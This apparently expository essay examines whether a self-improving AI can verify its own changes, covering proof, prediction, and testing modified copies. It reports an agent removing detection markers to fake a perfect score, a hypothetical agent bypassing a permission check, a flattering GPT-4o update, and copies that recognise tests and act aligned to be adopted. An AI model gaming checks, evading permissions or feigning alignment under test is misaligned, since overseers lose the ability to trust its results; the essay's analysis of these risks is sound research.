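In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs from a study of three verified distributed systems, which coordinate several computers. None of the bugs contradicted what the proofs had established. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

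Something as simple as changing what a number measures can make a specification wrong. Suppose an evaluator estimates how many errors each draft would make, and its specification requires it to choose the draft with the lower number. The system then switches to estimating performance, where higher is better, but keeps the specification. It can now prove that a new evaluator meets the specification, install it and choose the worse draft every time.

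False axioms threaten the whole series of changes, but they don't add a new risk with each change. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff saw this as the advantage of proof. Specifications do add a new risk each time if the system writes a new one for every change. If one specification in 1,000 contains a fatal mistake, the system has the same 37 per cent chance as before of surviving 1,000 changes, even if every proof is perfect. The Gödel machine judges every rewrite by the utility function it already has, so it doesn't write a new specification each time. It can replace that function only after proving that the new one is better by the old one's standard. But it has to prove how each rewrite will affect its success in the world, which is much harder than proving that a routine sorts files.

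Neural networks are especially hard to specify. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. One property might be that the network will not tell a pilot to turn when the other aircraft is far away. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody has precisely defined what makes its answers good.

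Any proof about a physical system also depends on a model of the hardware. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that could make many common processors leak secret data through small differences in timing. The seL4 proofs remained valid, but they did not model that kind of timing, so a program on an affected processor might still have been able to read data it should not have had access to.

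Models of the wider world are even less certain. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that an agent has to assume prior probabilities before it can prove anything about its surroundings. If those probabilities are arbitrary, its proofs about the world are no more reliable than ordinary statistical calculations.

The checker can be wrong too. At a hacking contest in 2020, a researcher used a mistake in the Linux checker to gain full control of a computer. Designers reduce this risk by making the trusted part of a checker as small as possible, and they can also verify the checker's code. But proving that the checker's logic is sound requires assumptions stronger than that logic, for much the same reason that a parent cannot fully trust a child that uses the same axioms.

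### The case for experience instead

Nivel and Thórisson drew the opposite lesson from these difficulties and argued that a self-programming system has to learn by experiment. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) assume that any physical system has too little knowledge, time and memory to find the best possible behaviour. They expect only its best effort, and they restrict their design to jobs that don't require strictly predictable behaviour. Their system, AERA, starts with a small amount of code, builds models of itself and its surroundings, and drops components that perform poorly. By watching people, a prototype learned to take part in conversations using speech and gestures. AERA cannot rewrite the part that manages its motivations, because its designers feared it might otherwise escape their constraints.

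Steunebrink later developed this approach under the name experience-based AI. *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016) reports the project's three objections to proof: proofs rely on idealised assumptions about the world, Löb's theorem makes systems gradually lose trust in their successors, and finding a worthwhile change that the system can prove beneficial takes either great foresight or an impossibly long search. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016), one of the main criticisms of relying on proof, adds that a system might perfectly optimise itself for a utility function that was wrong from the start. Schmidhuber was also an author of the best-known proposal for relying on proof.

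In slides from a talk, Steunebrink (2017) says self-modifications should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. For example, a robot that often drops wet cups might add a new rule for gripping them while keeping its old one. It could try the new rule occasionally without proving anything in advance, then use it more if it worked and discard it if it didn't.

The objection about idealised assumptions seems the strongest of the three, at least for changes whose value depends on the outside world. It is weaker for changes that only make existing code faster. The problem with Löb's theorem affects only changes to the prover, and a fixed checker would avoid most of it. The objection about search is weaker than it was in 2016, because AI systems have become much better at proposing changes and writing proofs.

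Judging components by experience also has limits. A rating covers only situations that have already come up, and a component can earn a good rating without doing good work. Eurisko's heuristic H59, for example, did so by adding its name to other heuristics' discoveries. Steunebrink and colleagues concede that careful programming cannot stop a system from getting around its built-in drives, for example by altering its own hardware. They rely on teaching and testing the system as it grows to reveal whether it has accepted its constraints.

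The two approaches can work together, and Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he was pursuing both in case one failed. A designer could prove a small checker correct, protect it from change and let the rest of the system learn from experience. A system that cannot experiment could still use the checker, but it would have no ratings to guide its other changes. It would have to either reject every change it could not prove safe or accept some on weaker grounds.

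## Predicting what a change will do without running it

A system that cannot prove a change safe can still predict what the change will do. It can read the new code, work out the consequences, look for ways the code could fail, and install the change if it finds none. Human programmers routinely reason this way, but they then run the program to check whether they were right.

### Zero-shot reasoning

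The writer who introduced the term "zero-shot reasoning" in 2018 required its high confidence to be *calibrated*, so that conclusions held with 99 per cent confidence turn out right 99 per cent of the time. Most human planning is "few-shot", because people usually need a few rounds of trial and correction to get a new kind of project right, and more rounds the less it resembles their past work. They come closest to zero-shot reasoning in pure mathematics. The writer hoped to find something that does for a plan to build a rocket what a formal proof does for a theorem.

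The writer gave the example of a plan with 20 parts, all of which have to work. The planner thinks each part has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, and so expects the plan to succeed 98 per cent of the time. But three of the parts have only an 80 per cent chance, because of situations the planner never considered. The plan's true chance of success is 0.999^17 × 0.8^3, or about 50 per cent. If a plan had 100 parts and the planner misjudged the same proportion of them, its chance would be about 3 per cent.

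More checking may not help much, because the planner needs to find the three bad parts and all 20 look equally safe. Making the other 17 perfect would raise the chance of success only from 50 to 51 per cent.

The writer concluded that people cannot find their own blind spots by thinking harder. However thoroughly someone checks a plan, they still have to assume that there are no faults in the places they didn't look. Intel's engineers cared a great deal about arithmetic, but in 1994 their Pentium processor was found to get some divisions wrong, and Intel now uses formal verification.

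This conclusion seems slightly too strong. People sometimes find their own blind spots by thinking, for example by going through a list of other people's mistakes or by working out an answer in two unrelated ways and noticing that the results differ. But they can't tell by thinking when they have found the last one, and a system that risks fatal damage needs to know that.

The writer also thought it roughly 85 per cent likely that people need a formal theory of zero-shot reasoning before they can build a *knowably* safe self-improving AI, but only about 20 per cent likely that they need it before they can build AI capable of a "pivotal act" (a decisive action that makes the world much safer from dangerous AI). The writer thought it about 70 per cent likely that conceptual progress on the theory would bring progress on neighbouring problems, such as getting an AI to accept correction. These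 are personal judgements, and the 85 per cent is not an estimate of how often self-improvement goes wrong, because an AI might improve itself safely without anyone being able to know beforehand that it would.

A very intelligent AI would probably want to become a good zero-shot reasoner, whatever its other goals, as the writer suspected. But if it has to get there by changing itself, it must make the early changes with the poorer reasoning it starts with. (Objections to the 2018 proposal come up later, with tests on copies.)

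### How often people get a change right the first time

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined bug fixes in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. In a sample of fixes for bugs found after release, at least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of the fixes were themselves wrong and had affected users. Bug fixes should be among the easier changes to get right, because the programmer already knows that something is wrong and has usually seen it happen.

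Concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous events, were the hardest to fix, and 39 per cent of those fixes were wrong. A system that replaces its own parts while it runs would face many timing problems of this kind. Yin and colleagues also found that the developers and reviewers of bad fixes often didn't know the code well enough. For 27 per cent of the bad fixes, the developer had never worked on the affected files.

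A change can also work as its designer intended and still not help. Large websites measure whether a change helps by showing the old version to some users and the new version to others, chosen at random. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's book on such experiments (2020), reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved what they were meant to improve. Roughly another third made no measurable difference, and the rest made things worse. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009) calls the company's results humbling and questions whether people are as good at ranking ideas in advance as they believe.

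People also overlook good ideas. A Microsoft employee suggested longer headlines for advertisements on the company's search engine, Bing, but nobody expected much from the idea, and it went untried for more than six months. When a developer tried it, revenue rose by 12 per cent, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

Only about 10 to 20 per cent of ideas succeeded on some measures that engineers at Bing and Google had already optimised heavily. This may be a bad sign for self-improvement, because a system that has made the obvious improvements will have to choose among ideas that mostly fail. But Kohavi, Tang and Xu point out that some fields have better results. Predicting what millions of people will click on is probably much harder than predicting whether a routine will sort files faster.

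These rates don't apply directly to a more capable reasoner. An AI could read every file that a change affects, which would remove one of the causes that Yin and colleagues found, and it wouldn't get tired. But it would probably attempt harder changes to a more complicated program.

The rates also come from people who lost little by being wrong. A web developer who can test an idea next week has little reason to spend a month thinking about it. Programmers take far more care when mistakes have serious consequences. In 1996, the journalist Charles Fishman reported that the last three versions of the Space Shuttle's flight software, at about 420,000 lines each, had one known error apiece. But that team tested its software extensively as well as reviewing it, so the low error count can't be credited to care alone.

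### AI forecasts of research results

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems predict the results of AI research experiments, the kind of prediction a self-improving AI would need.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models could tell which of two competing ideas from conference papers had done better on a set of benchmarks, without seeing the results. A pair might be two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, gave it a tool for finding earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than the model's knowledge cutoff. It chose correctly 77 per cent of the time. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 and the other models they tried did little or no better than guessing.

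Wen and colleagues also gave 45 pairs on language processing to human experts, with five experts voting on each pair. The experts got 22 right (48.9 per cent) and the trained system got 29 (64.4 per cent). When only the best expert on each topic was counted, chosen with hindsight, the humans got 27. The sample is too small to show that the system is clearly better than the best experts, but the results suggest that experience in a field is a poor substitute for running the experiment.

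On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system got 63.6 per cent right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 12.

The 2018 writer claimed that people could not train an AI to be better at zero-shot reasoning than they are, because they have too few good examples to show it. Wen and colleagues trained their system on the results of experiments rather than human forecasts, so human skill didn't limit it in the same way. This method only works where somebody has already run many experiments.

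Later studies found similar accuracy. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with only 8 billion parameters to 77.1 per cent accuracy on pairs from public leaderboards, while GPT-5 reached 61.1 per cent without special training. Their test used pairs whose scores were about one, two or three standard deviations apart, so it left out pairs with closer scores.

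Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, tested forecasts on complete programs instead of descriptions of ideas. Their best model picked the better of two programs 61.5 per cent of the time over 18,438 comparisons. When it had to pick the best from a longer list, it succeeded 31.1 per cent of the time. Even so, an agent that used the forecasts to decide which programs to run reached good solutions about six times faster than one that ran everything, though it still ran the programs it chose.

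Picking the better of two ideas is different from recognising a dangerous one. Published ideas have usually worked at least once, and Zheng and colleagues used only programs that had run successfully, so these tests contain almost nothing like a fatal change. *MLE-World* (2026) comes a little closer because its model reads a program and predicts whether it will crash, as well as what it will print and what score it will get. But a crash stops only the program being studied and does not affect the model making the prediction.

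Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, also asked models to predict the size of a change's effect. Three models proposed 288 changes to programs for tasks such as recognising dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. The researchers tested each change in a real training run, and five current models predicted the new score from the code and the proposed edit.

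The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of 82 per cent of the changes. Its forecasts had an R² of 0.49, meaning that they accounted for about half of the variation in the actual results. Longer reasoning improved the forecasts, which had an R² of only 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting. Some of the remaining error may come from chance variation in the results, because Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once.

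Some of the errors were large. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed penalising large weights ten times as heavily at one stage of the dog breed program, and expected the change to make the program worse. Opus 5.5 also predicted that the score would fall, by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

All five models tended to predict smaller changes than occurred. Bansal and colleagues treat this as underestimation, but it may not be a fault in the models, because an unsure forecaster should usually predict something closer to the average. It could still be dangerous for a self-improving system, which might forecast only mild harm from a change that will do enormous harm.

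### Foresight that depends on earlier experiments

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much records of past experiments improve a model's forecasts. They collected 2,653 records from nine research settings, where the experiments had used about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 processors. In the first test, the model forecast the results of new experiments in five of those settings, with and without records from the same setting. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of the experiments, the forecasts scored an average of 0.51 without the records and 0.77 with them.

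Records helped more than extra reasoning effort. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved its score from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records and keeping reasoning effort at the lowest level improved its score to 0.89. Across 13 models, the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them.

This seems bad for a system that cannot experiment, but the system is barred only from experimenting with its own changes. It could start with a library of experiments that other people had run on other systems. Wang and colleagues found that records from different settings also helped, though less. In a separate test, these records raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.73.

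Old records can also mislead. In several of the settings, variants of a training method called Muon had improved the model. A simple statistical forecast based on those records predicted that another variant would improve a small model called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. A language model given no records predicted the harm almost exactly, presumably because its prediction accounted for Nanochat's existing use of Muon. A self-improving system could easily make the same mistake as the statistical forecast, since each improvement it adopts makes it less like the systems in its library.

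AI developers already make some impressively accurate predictions about systems that they have not yet built. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, falls smoothly as the model, its training data and the computing power grow. Such relationships are called scaling laws. A simple one has the form

L = aC^(−b) + c,

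where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing used in training, and a, b and c are positive numbers that researchers estimate by training small models. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

The equation can't be used until someone has run experiments to measure a, b and c. It can also be wrong in ways that only further experiments reveal. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that data should grow just as fast as model size. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, which outperformed an earlier model that was four times its size and had used the same amount of computing. A scaling law for the loss also doesn't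 predict what a model will do in a particular conversation.

Developers use a related method to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as how much the weights change at each training step. The best settings for a small network are often wrong for a large one. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out mathematically how to set up networks so that many of the best settings stay nearly the same as a network gets wider. In 2022, they tuned the settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took about 7 per cent as much computation as training the large model.

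The method is called "zero-shot" because nobody tries different settings on the large model. Instead, the researchers tried many settings on the small one, so they were testing a closely related system. The mathematics let them run fewer experiments, and ones that took less compute, but they still had to experiment.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

A self-improving system might predict better than an outside forecaster because it has information about itself that the forecaster lacks. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence of this in language models. One model learned to predict features of its own answers, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. A second model learned to predict the same features from examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, so it apparently used information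 that the examples did not contain. But it had this advantage only on simple tasks.

Binder and colleagues also trained the first model further so that its behaviour changed, and its predictions about itself changed to match. The model made these predictions after the change, whereas the old version of a system in the argument would have to predict the new version's behaviour before the new version existed.

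In Bansal and colleagues' study, the models had to predict the effects of changes to programs other than their own. When asked for changes that would improve the score, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 88 per cent of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62 per cent and Kimi K3 52 per cent. The researchers found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own proposals than about others', so bias towards their own proposals seems to be a small source of error.

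Predicting how further training will affect a model's goals may be harder. When Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a survey of experts, conducted before the result was published, showed it was highly unexpected. A self-improving AI might also have failed to predict it.

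### Whether a system can simulate itself

Yampolskiy argues that a system may be unable to predict itself even in principle. A complete model of the system would fill all of its memory and leave no room to record the result. If the system adds more memory, that memory becomes part of the system and needs modelling too, and so on without end. The system may also be computationally irreducible, which means that there is no way to predict its result faster than by running it.

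The memory argument works against a system that tries to simulate all of itself, including the simulation. A parent predicting a child only has to simulate the child. If the child will run on one machine and the parent has two, the parent can use the second machine's memory without including it in the model of the child. But simulating the child step by step amounts to running it, so the ban on experiments already excludes most of what the memory limit rules out.

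The system needs to answer only a few particular questions about a change, and it can often do so without a full simulation. A program might use nearly a million additions to sum the whole numbers from 1 to a million, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total, 500,000,500,000, directly. Even without such a formula, some facts about a program may be easy to predict. If a chess program chooses only from a correct list of legal moves, someone reading its code can tell that it will never make an illegal move, even if they can't predict which moves it will make.

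Some useful questions are harder to answer. Whether the new version will ever write outside its own memory may depend on a few lines of code, but whether it will still have the current version's goals after a year of learning may depend on nearly everything in the system and much of what happens to it. Irreducibility is a more serious obstacle to answering the second question, especially in a neural network, where nobody can point to the lines of code that produce a goal.

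### The accuracy a system would need

Today's forecasts are already accurate enough to help choose improvements, and a wrong choice usually wastes only some time. Bansal and colleagues use a simple statistical model in which a forecaster with an R² of 0.49, picking the idea it rates highest from a large set, can expect about 70 per cent of the gain from the best idea.

Avoiding fatal damage requires far more reliable predictions. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 changes, a system must keep the risk of fatal damage to about one in 100,000 per change. Fable 5.1's intended improvements failed to improve the score 12 per cent of the time. If a system's changes to itself failed as often, no more than one in 12,000 of those failures could be fatal. Fatal failures may be that rare for routine changes, but none of these studies measured how often they occur.

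A cautious system could accept only the changes it was most confident in. Zheng and colleagues found that their models' stated confidence was a fairly good guide to their accuracy, so accepting only those changes would remove some errors. But the system would have to distinguish a change that is 99.9 per cent safe from one that is 99.999 per cent safe. In the 20-part plan, the planner was just as confident about the three bad parts as about the rest.

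It would also be very hard to show that a predictor was accurate enough. If a predictor makes n independent judgements without a fatal mistake, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of such mistakes is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 judgements against what really happened. Even if the model had got all 18,438 of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons right, this would have shown only that its rate was below about one in 6,000. It would have shown even less than that because the comparisons reused the same 895 programs, so they were not fully independent.

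A system that cannot experiment cannot collect such a record for changes to itself. It could use a record from other systems, if one existed, but it would have to predict that its own changes were similar enough for the record to apply.

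## Testing changed copies before adopting them

Software is easy to copy, so a system could collect such a record by experiment. It would copy itself, change the copy, give it some work and watch what happened. If the copy crashed, the original would delete it and lose only some computing time. This possibility is the main objection to the argument's first premise, that the system cannot try a change before adopting it.

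A test copy is much like the child that a parent builds, except that it does not take control during the test. The original can stop the copy when the test ends, then either make the same change to its own code or leave that code unchanged.

### The exchange in 2018

Shah (2018) raised the objection in *Alignment Newsletter #13* as soon as the post on zero-shot reasoning appeared. He argued that the post assumed an AI with an explicit utility function, which a change might easily alter in a random direction. In the powerful AI systems he expected, a bad change to one part would probably make the system worse at its work without changing what it was trying to do, and the system would still be competent enough to notice and undo the change. He conceded that this self-correction would fail dramatically if a change drastically altered the system's behaviour.

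His example was OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that learned to play the video game Dota 2 by trial and error. A bug penalised the networks for reaching level 25, which should have been an achievement, but they still learned to play well.

In the post's comments, another reader suspected that many harmless bugs are pairs of bugs that cancel out. For example, a program that minimises its score when it should maximise it will work if the score also has the wrong sign. An AI that corrected only one of the two mistakes would stop working properly. Shah answered that the failure would be obvious at once, so the AI would either undo the correction or find the second mistake.

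The reader then asked about changes to the way an AI makes or judges its own modifications, and cited Eurisko as a program that had disabled itself and needed its programmer to restart it. Shah agreed that these changes need extra care, but he thought an AI could change a copy of itself and test the copy on problems where it expected the change to help or do harm. He would trust himself with a tool for modifying humans if he understood it reasonably well and could test it first, and an AI could test a tool for modifying itself far more easily.

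They disagreed about whether an AI would know when to be careful. Shah imagined a general reasoner that would realise a change might damage its ability to fix mistakes, and would therefore try it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can do little harm. The reader thought that judging self-modifications correctly might require a complicated theory, and that an AI might be able to modify itself before it realised it needed one. For instance, it might believe that a change would affect its actions but not its values, and count on its future self to be disappointed by any bad results and correct them. If the change also altered what disappointed it, it would not correct them. Shah replied that such an AI would be much less sensible than a person.

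Both seem right, but about different changes. A test on old drafts would quickly expose the reversed evaluator from the start of the argument. If a new evaluator disagreed with the old one about 12 drafts out of 200, the original system could install those 12 drafts in copies and find out which evaluator was right. But if a system wrongly believed that a change would not affect its values, it would probably test only the copy's skills, and the copy would pass. Even if the system tested the copy's values, it would need to know what answers a sound copy should give.

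### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Shah also predicted that self-modification would arise as one task among many for an AI that could already do general work. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits that description quite closely. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) start from the view that nobody can prove in practice that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Even a new tool may help or hinder a coding agent, depending on how developers trained its language model. So they try each change and measure the result.

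Each agent in their system is a Python program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agents modify only the program around it, including its tools and its way of working. A run begins with an archive containing one simple agent and then repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that have scored well and have few working children. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection.
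2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent, the child. The parent's original version stays in the archive.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. The most promising children attempt 200 in all on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real faults in Python software.
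5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. The system discards the rest.

A changed copy that can no longer edit code could never repair itself. In this system, that failure uses up one attempt.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. The agents had learned, for example, to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best one. The improvements still helped when Zhang and colleagues put a newer language model into the first and best agents. The first agent then scored 19.0 per cent and the best 59.5.

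A second run used Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the run but 30.7 per cent on the full set, while the first agent scored about 14 per cent on both. Part of the best agent's lead on the small sample was probably luck, as with a parent's highest-rated draft. Benchmarks can also be faulty. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that at least 59 per cent of the 138 harder tasks it had checked, in the version of SWE-bench that Zhang and colleagues used, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

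Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without the archive, so that each agent modified only the latest working version. The system did worse this way because one poor change made every later improvement harder. In the full system, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. A system that accepted only immediate improvements would have missed this route to the best agent.

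The Darwin Gödel Machine evaluated its agents largely by their scores on a benchmark. The researchers wrote the archive and the selection rule and kept them fixed, so the agents could not change either. Eurisko's only independent judge was Lenat, and Ren and colleagues attribute much of its success to him.

A fixed judge can still receive false information. In a separate experiment, described in an appendix, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its agents from claiming to have used tools that they had not used. An agent might, for instance, make up the output of a successful test without running the test. The researchers' checking program used special markers in the logs to tell real tool use from invented tool use. One agent removed the markers, against its instructions, and got a perfect score because the program could no longer detect false claims.

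Eurisko's heuristic H59 had used much the same trick. The researchers discovered the cheating by reading the agent's code. If they hadn't, its perfect score would have made it a likely parent for later agents.

### Later self-modifying systems

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself, since changing its own code is a programming task. Results from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, another 2025 system, give some reason to doubt this. Its designers found that an agent's own score was often a poor guide to how well its descendants did, so they judged each agent partly by the scores of its descendants, which the search builds and tests anyway. They reported better results than the Darwin Gödel Machine's with less computing time.

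Live-SWE-agent, from the same year, modifies itself while working on a programming problem. It starts with little more than the ability to run commands and writes new tools as it works. It tests a tool by using it on the problem. A bad tool may spoil that job but need not affect the next one.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent can edit even the procedure they use to modify themselves, and they have improved at several kinds of task.

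The Gödel Agent changes its own code in place while it runs. In 100 runs on mathematics problems, its performance fell temporarily in 92, and in 14 it finished worse than it had started. Four runs ended because the agent had broken itself, typically by damaging the code it used for self-improvement. This is one of the few published measurements of how often a self-modifying system breaks itself. Each run could include several changes, so the rate per change was probably below 4 per cent, but it was still far above the 1 in 100,000 that a system needs for a 99 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 changes.

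All of these systems judge changes by running them. We can therefore learn a good deal from their success about how useful it is to have disposable copies, but very little about what a system could achieve by reasoning alone.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a changed copy fails fatally on a fraction p of the tasks it meets. If the tasks are independent, its chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the same 95 per cent limit that applied to a predictor's clean record, so a copy also needs about 300,000 clean tests to show that p is below 0.00001. If it fails one, it needs about 474,000 tests in all.

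To estimate how often a system's changes are fatal, the rule needs a different change in each test. To make 1,000 changes, each with a proven risk below 1 in 100,000, a system would first have to try 300,000 changes on copies of itself.

The system can estimate how often *one* change will cause a fatal failure by repeatedly testing the same changed copy on new tasks. For a 99 per cent chance of completing a million tasks after the change without a fatal failure, the failure rate has to be below about 1 in 100 million per task. Showing that would take about 300 million tests without a fatal failure.

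Many copies can run tests at the same time, which makes testing much faster. If a test takes one minute, 1,000 computers can run 300,000 tests in five hours. If a test takes four hours, as a serious programming job might, the same 300,000 tests take 50 days, and the next change takes another 50. Zhang and colleagues gave their best agents 200 tasks. Even if an agent completed all of them, that would show only that its failure rate was below about 1.5 per cent.

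Aviation engineers have faced the same difficulty. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the same rule, confirming this by testing one machine would take about 340,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that testing alone could not establish such reliability for software.

But a test can be very useful without certifying anything. The table shows how the chance that a faulty copy passes every test depends on how often the fault appears.

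| The fault shows itself in | Chance of passing 200 tests | 5,000 tests | 300,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 task in 100 | 13% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 95% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.998% | 99.95% | 97% |

Suppose that ten of the 1,000 changes a system proposes contain a fatal fault, and that each fault appears in one task in 1,000. A system that adopts all the changes untested will eventually be ruined. If it first tests each changed copy on 5,000 tasks, it has about a 93 per cent chance of catching all ten faults. But if each fault appears in only one task in 100,000, the same tests will more likely than not catch none of them.

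The 3/n rule uses only the test results, not anything else the system knows. If the system has read the new code and found that the code can't write outside its own memory, it doesn't need a million tests to check that. The rule applies to whatever is still uncertain after such reasoning. It is also valid only if the test tasks resemble the tasks the system will meet later, which no number of passes can establish.

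### Measuring a small gain

Tests of whether a change *helps* need many trials too. In Turchin's chess example, the new version won 5,050 games to 4,950, which is only one standard deviation above an even result. If the two versions were equally strong and never drew, the new one would still do at least that well in about one of every six such matches.

The programs would have to play roughly 27,000 games for the same lead of one percentage point to reach the usual 95 per cent standard of evidence, or 38,000 if the test also had to allow for the new version being worse. Even then, a program with a true lead of that size would fail about half the time, because luck would push its score below the threshold. To pass four times in five, it would need about 62,000 games under the first test or 78,000 under the second.

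Draws reduce the number of games needed because they make the total score less variable. If 60 per cent of games were draws and the new version had the same lead in total score, the number needed would fall from between 27,000 and 38,000 to between about 11,000 and 15,000. So the chess programmer's estimate of more than 10,000 games may be about right for programs that often draw, even though the example is wrong. Turchin says a home computer plays 10,000 games in about a day, so either number is feasible.

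A system that tests many changes needs a stricter standard for accepting each one. If it tries 100 useless changes and accepts any that pass at the 95 per cent level, it will accept about five of them. Even if none of these is fatal, each adds code that may contain a hidden fault.

### What a good score can hide

Some faults take a long time to appear. In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that the generators on a Boeing 787 could all shut down at once if the aircraft stayed powered for 248 days, apparently because a counter in their control software would overflow. No shorter test of ordinary operation would have revealed the fault, although someone reading the code carefully might have found it within hours. A change to an AI's goals could also stay hidden until the AI faced a choice where the old and new goals would lead to different actions.

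The 2018 post describes a worse kind of delay. A small bug might create a security flaw that does no harm until a process inside the AI, with goals of its own, begins to exploit it, perhaps suddenly. Shah thought this concern was reasonable but doubted that better zero-shot reasoning would remove the risk, because theorists had found a similar problem even in an idealised reasoner with unlimited computing power.

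A test can also miss damage to an ability it doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of their system that judged its agents only on Python tasks. Its best agent was slightly better at Python than an agent selected on all the languages, but worse at the other languages, which the Python score alone would not have shown.

A test may fail to measure safety. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that gets round a permission check to finish a job, receives a high score for finishing it, and saves the trick as a reusable skill. They recommend checking security when selecting changes, because a test that rewards only finished work will keep favouring such tricks. Their example is hypothetical, but OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update did well in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with users, though some expert testers felt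 that its behaviour was slightly off. After release it flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. None of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured flattery.

Simulated surroundings can differ from real ones in ways that hide a failure. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself less than a minute after launch in 1996. Its guidance system reused software that had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew a different path, and a measurement of its sideways speed became too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The engineers had not tested the guidance unit on a simulated Ariane 5 flight. A backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way.

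A self-improving system may be especially prone to this. As it gets more capable, it will probably take on new kinds of work, and its old test tasks will resemble that work less and less. Shah would presumably answer that the system should keep monitoring itself after it adopts a change. That would help with faults that only degrade performance, but it means relying on revision as well as testing.

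### Copies that recognise a test

A copy that can tell when the original is testing it may behave differently during the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models transcripts of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and a small group of humans scored 0.92. Models did better on transcripts of agents using tools, the setting closest to self-modification.

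Those models were only sorting records, and a model may recognise a test without acting on it. But models also comment on tests while taking them. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model had said it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated examiner. By February 2026, Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

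A copy of a self-improving system would be in an even better position than these models, because it would start with all the original's memories, including any plans for the test. The original could avoid part of this problem by choosing the tests after making the copy. It could also make the tests from real work it had recently done, if it removed the copy's memories of that work.

Most changed copies would have no reason to behave differently in a test, since they would have the same goals as the original and would want it to reject a bad change. But a copy whose goals had changed might want the original to adopt the change, and if it recognised the test, it could act as the original would until the test was over. A clean record would then be weak evidence however long it was, and the 3/n rule would not apply, because the test tasks would differ from later ones in a way that affected the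 copy's behaviour.

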